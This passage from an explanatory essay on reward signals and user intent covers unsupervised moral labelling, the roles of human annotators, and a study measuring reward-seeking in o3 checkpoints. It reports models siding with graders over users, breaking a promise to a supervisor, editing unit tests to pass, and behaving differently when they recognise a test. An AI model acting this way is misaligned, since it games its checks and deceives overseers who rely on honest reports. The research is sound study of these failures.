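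The objection still applies to faults that nobody discovers, since no text identifies them. Gao was mainly concerned with systems far more capable than people, and thought it plausible that ordinary human concepts would be good enough for a system that doesn't optimise very hard.

One could test how much a signal captures beyond reviewers' initial approval. This requires collecting approved programs that are newer than the model's training data and waiting until some turn out to have serious faults. One would then use the signal to rate every program as it stood on the day of approval. If the signal only predicts approval, it should hardly separate the faulty programs from the sound ones. If it separates them well, it carries information that the reviewers missed.

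### Moral judgments without labels

Alizadeh and colleagues applied ICM to moral questions, which are closer to values than what most experiments test. ICM's labels mostly matched crowdworkers' labels on everyday judgments from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments. A typical item asks whether it is polite to quit a job with no notice.

They also used 1,024 examples from each of four subjects in the ETHICS benchmark. Mistral 7B's accuracy on common-sense cases rose from 67 percent without examples to 96 percent with ICM. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on duties and justice rose from below 80 percent to about 94 percent. Both models remained weakest at judging which experience is more pleasant, with accuracy of 82 percent for Llama 70B and 60 percent for Mistral.

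A third test combined 38 human rights with 213 identities to make 8,094 statements, for example that women have the right to equal pay. Base models failed to affirm the right in 12.0 percent of cases, chat models in 9.9 percent and ICM in 4.1 percent. Alizadeh and colleagues read this as a reduction in social bias. But a method that labelled every statement "True" would make no errors, and ICM tends to give everything the same label. Some of the apparent errors may also be accurate descriptions of an unjust world, since denying that poor people *have* a right is different from denying that they *should* have it. All the models did much better on the "should" versions.

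Agreement with these benchmarks is fairly good evidence that base models represent widely shared moral views and that ICM's labels can follow them. It is weaker evidence about what is right. The Norm Bank is intended as a record of participants' opinions, not a standard to follow. The ETHICS annotators were English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and the dataset excludes ambiguous items. The two also overlap, because the Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS.

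The cases are too easy a test of intent in one respect, because a one-line scenario gives the annotator every relevant fact and leaves no hidden fault that could make approval and intent diverge. General norms also do not reveal what a particular user wants, as the failed search for a preference for sun poems showed. The study did not train an assistant, so it does not show how a policy would behave after learning from such labels.

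### Evidence and authority

Even perfect agreement with annotators would leave something out, if the annotators were there for more than their accuracy. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that they can have:

- As an extension of the designers, they apply the designers' preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. InstructGPT mostly worked this way. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, answered questions about edge cases and favoured labellers who agreed with them.
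- As evidence, they help establish some fact, such as whether a statement is false or whether a community would find it offensive.
- As an authority, they help decide what the system should do. Their judgment counts because of who they are, for instance a representative sample of the public, and not because they are likely to be correct.

Replacing people with a model does the least harm in the first role. If the model predicts the designers' rulings accurately, the designers can check a sample of its predictions and overrule any of the others.

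A model's judgments may be more accurate than a hurried annotator's, but a thousand samples from one model don't provide as much independent evidence as a thousand people would. Coyne points out that some harms are hard to anticipate for anyone except the people exposed to them. A model's training data may describe such harms, but its judgments can't reflect one that those people have not yet written about.

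Predicting a group's decisions, however accurately, does not give a model the authority to make them. If the developer promised a representative group the final say, the developer breaks that promise by using a forecast in place of the group's decision, even when the forecast is right.

According to Coyne, Constitutional AI mixes these roles. The designers express their preferences through the principles, and the model uses its training text to supply evidence about how to apply those principles. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative body chooses the principles, so people keep some authority while the model handles individual cases. This division seems reasonable, provided the body can inspect and overturn the model's rulings. Otherwise a developer could credit the public with decisions it never made. Coyne warns of a similar misattribution in RLHF, where responsibility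 seems to pass to annotators although the designers keep control.

Coyne writes about annotators, but something similar holds for a single user. The model's guess that friends want to split a bill equally is evidence, and usually good evidence, but if one of them says that each person should pay for what they ordered, that settles the matter. A signal that trains the model to stop asking makes it less accurate and also takes the decision away from the user. Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each. Under that approach, a model could check the arithmetic, while the user would still choose how to divide the bill.

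### A policy that follows its grader

Even a signal that matched intent exactly would not guarantee a policy that acts on intent. During training, a policy that does what users want earns the same reward as one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader is right. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

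1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a world in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. For example, the grader might prefer double quotation marks and users single ones.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model complying.
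3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared the styles.

If R₁ is the rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them and users do not, and R₂ is the rate when the preferences are reversed, the measure is

Δ = log(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − log(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive value means the model's judgment matches the grader's. The reversal matters because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might predict that users share it.

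The researchers applied this to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from one long reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more strongly with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

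They then tried a conflict with higher stakes, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, even though using it would complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task completed and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty | Broke the promise when the preferences were reversed | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
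| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

The late version could evidently represent what the leadership wanted, but that was not enough to make it act accordingly. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treated broken commitments as serious failures and then broke the promise.

The shortcut in the coding request produced a similar pattern. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models with rewards for passing unit tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. Both adjusted their coding style to the grader more than the original models did. The average difference in rates rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents contained nothing about altering tests, so Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

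The o3 trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. Among models with known loyalties, the method correctly identified those trained to please the grader or OpenAI's leadership. But when users were set against the grader, it recognised the user-pleasing model on only one of four sets of tasks. These weaknesses make the exact size of the effect uncertain, but they do not easily explain why it grew during training.

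The study did not use self-generated rewards, but the problem it describes does not depend on where the reward comes from. A policy might even predict a judge that shares its weights more easily than a panel of outside judges. A developer could test this by repeating the experiment with documents about the model's own judge, before and after several rounds of self-scoring.

Good results on a trusted sample would not be enough to show that a policy acts on what users want. Some models in the study recognised that they were being tested and chose the users' preference because they expected graders to reward it. To check for this, the developer has to vary the policy's beliefs about who is scoring it and see whether its behaviour changes.
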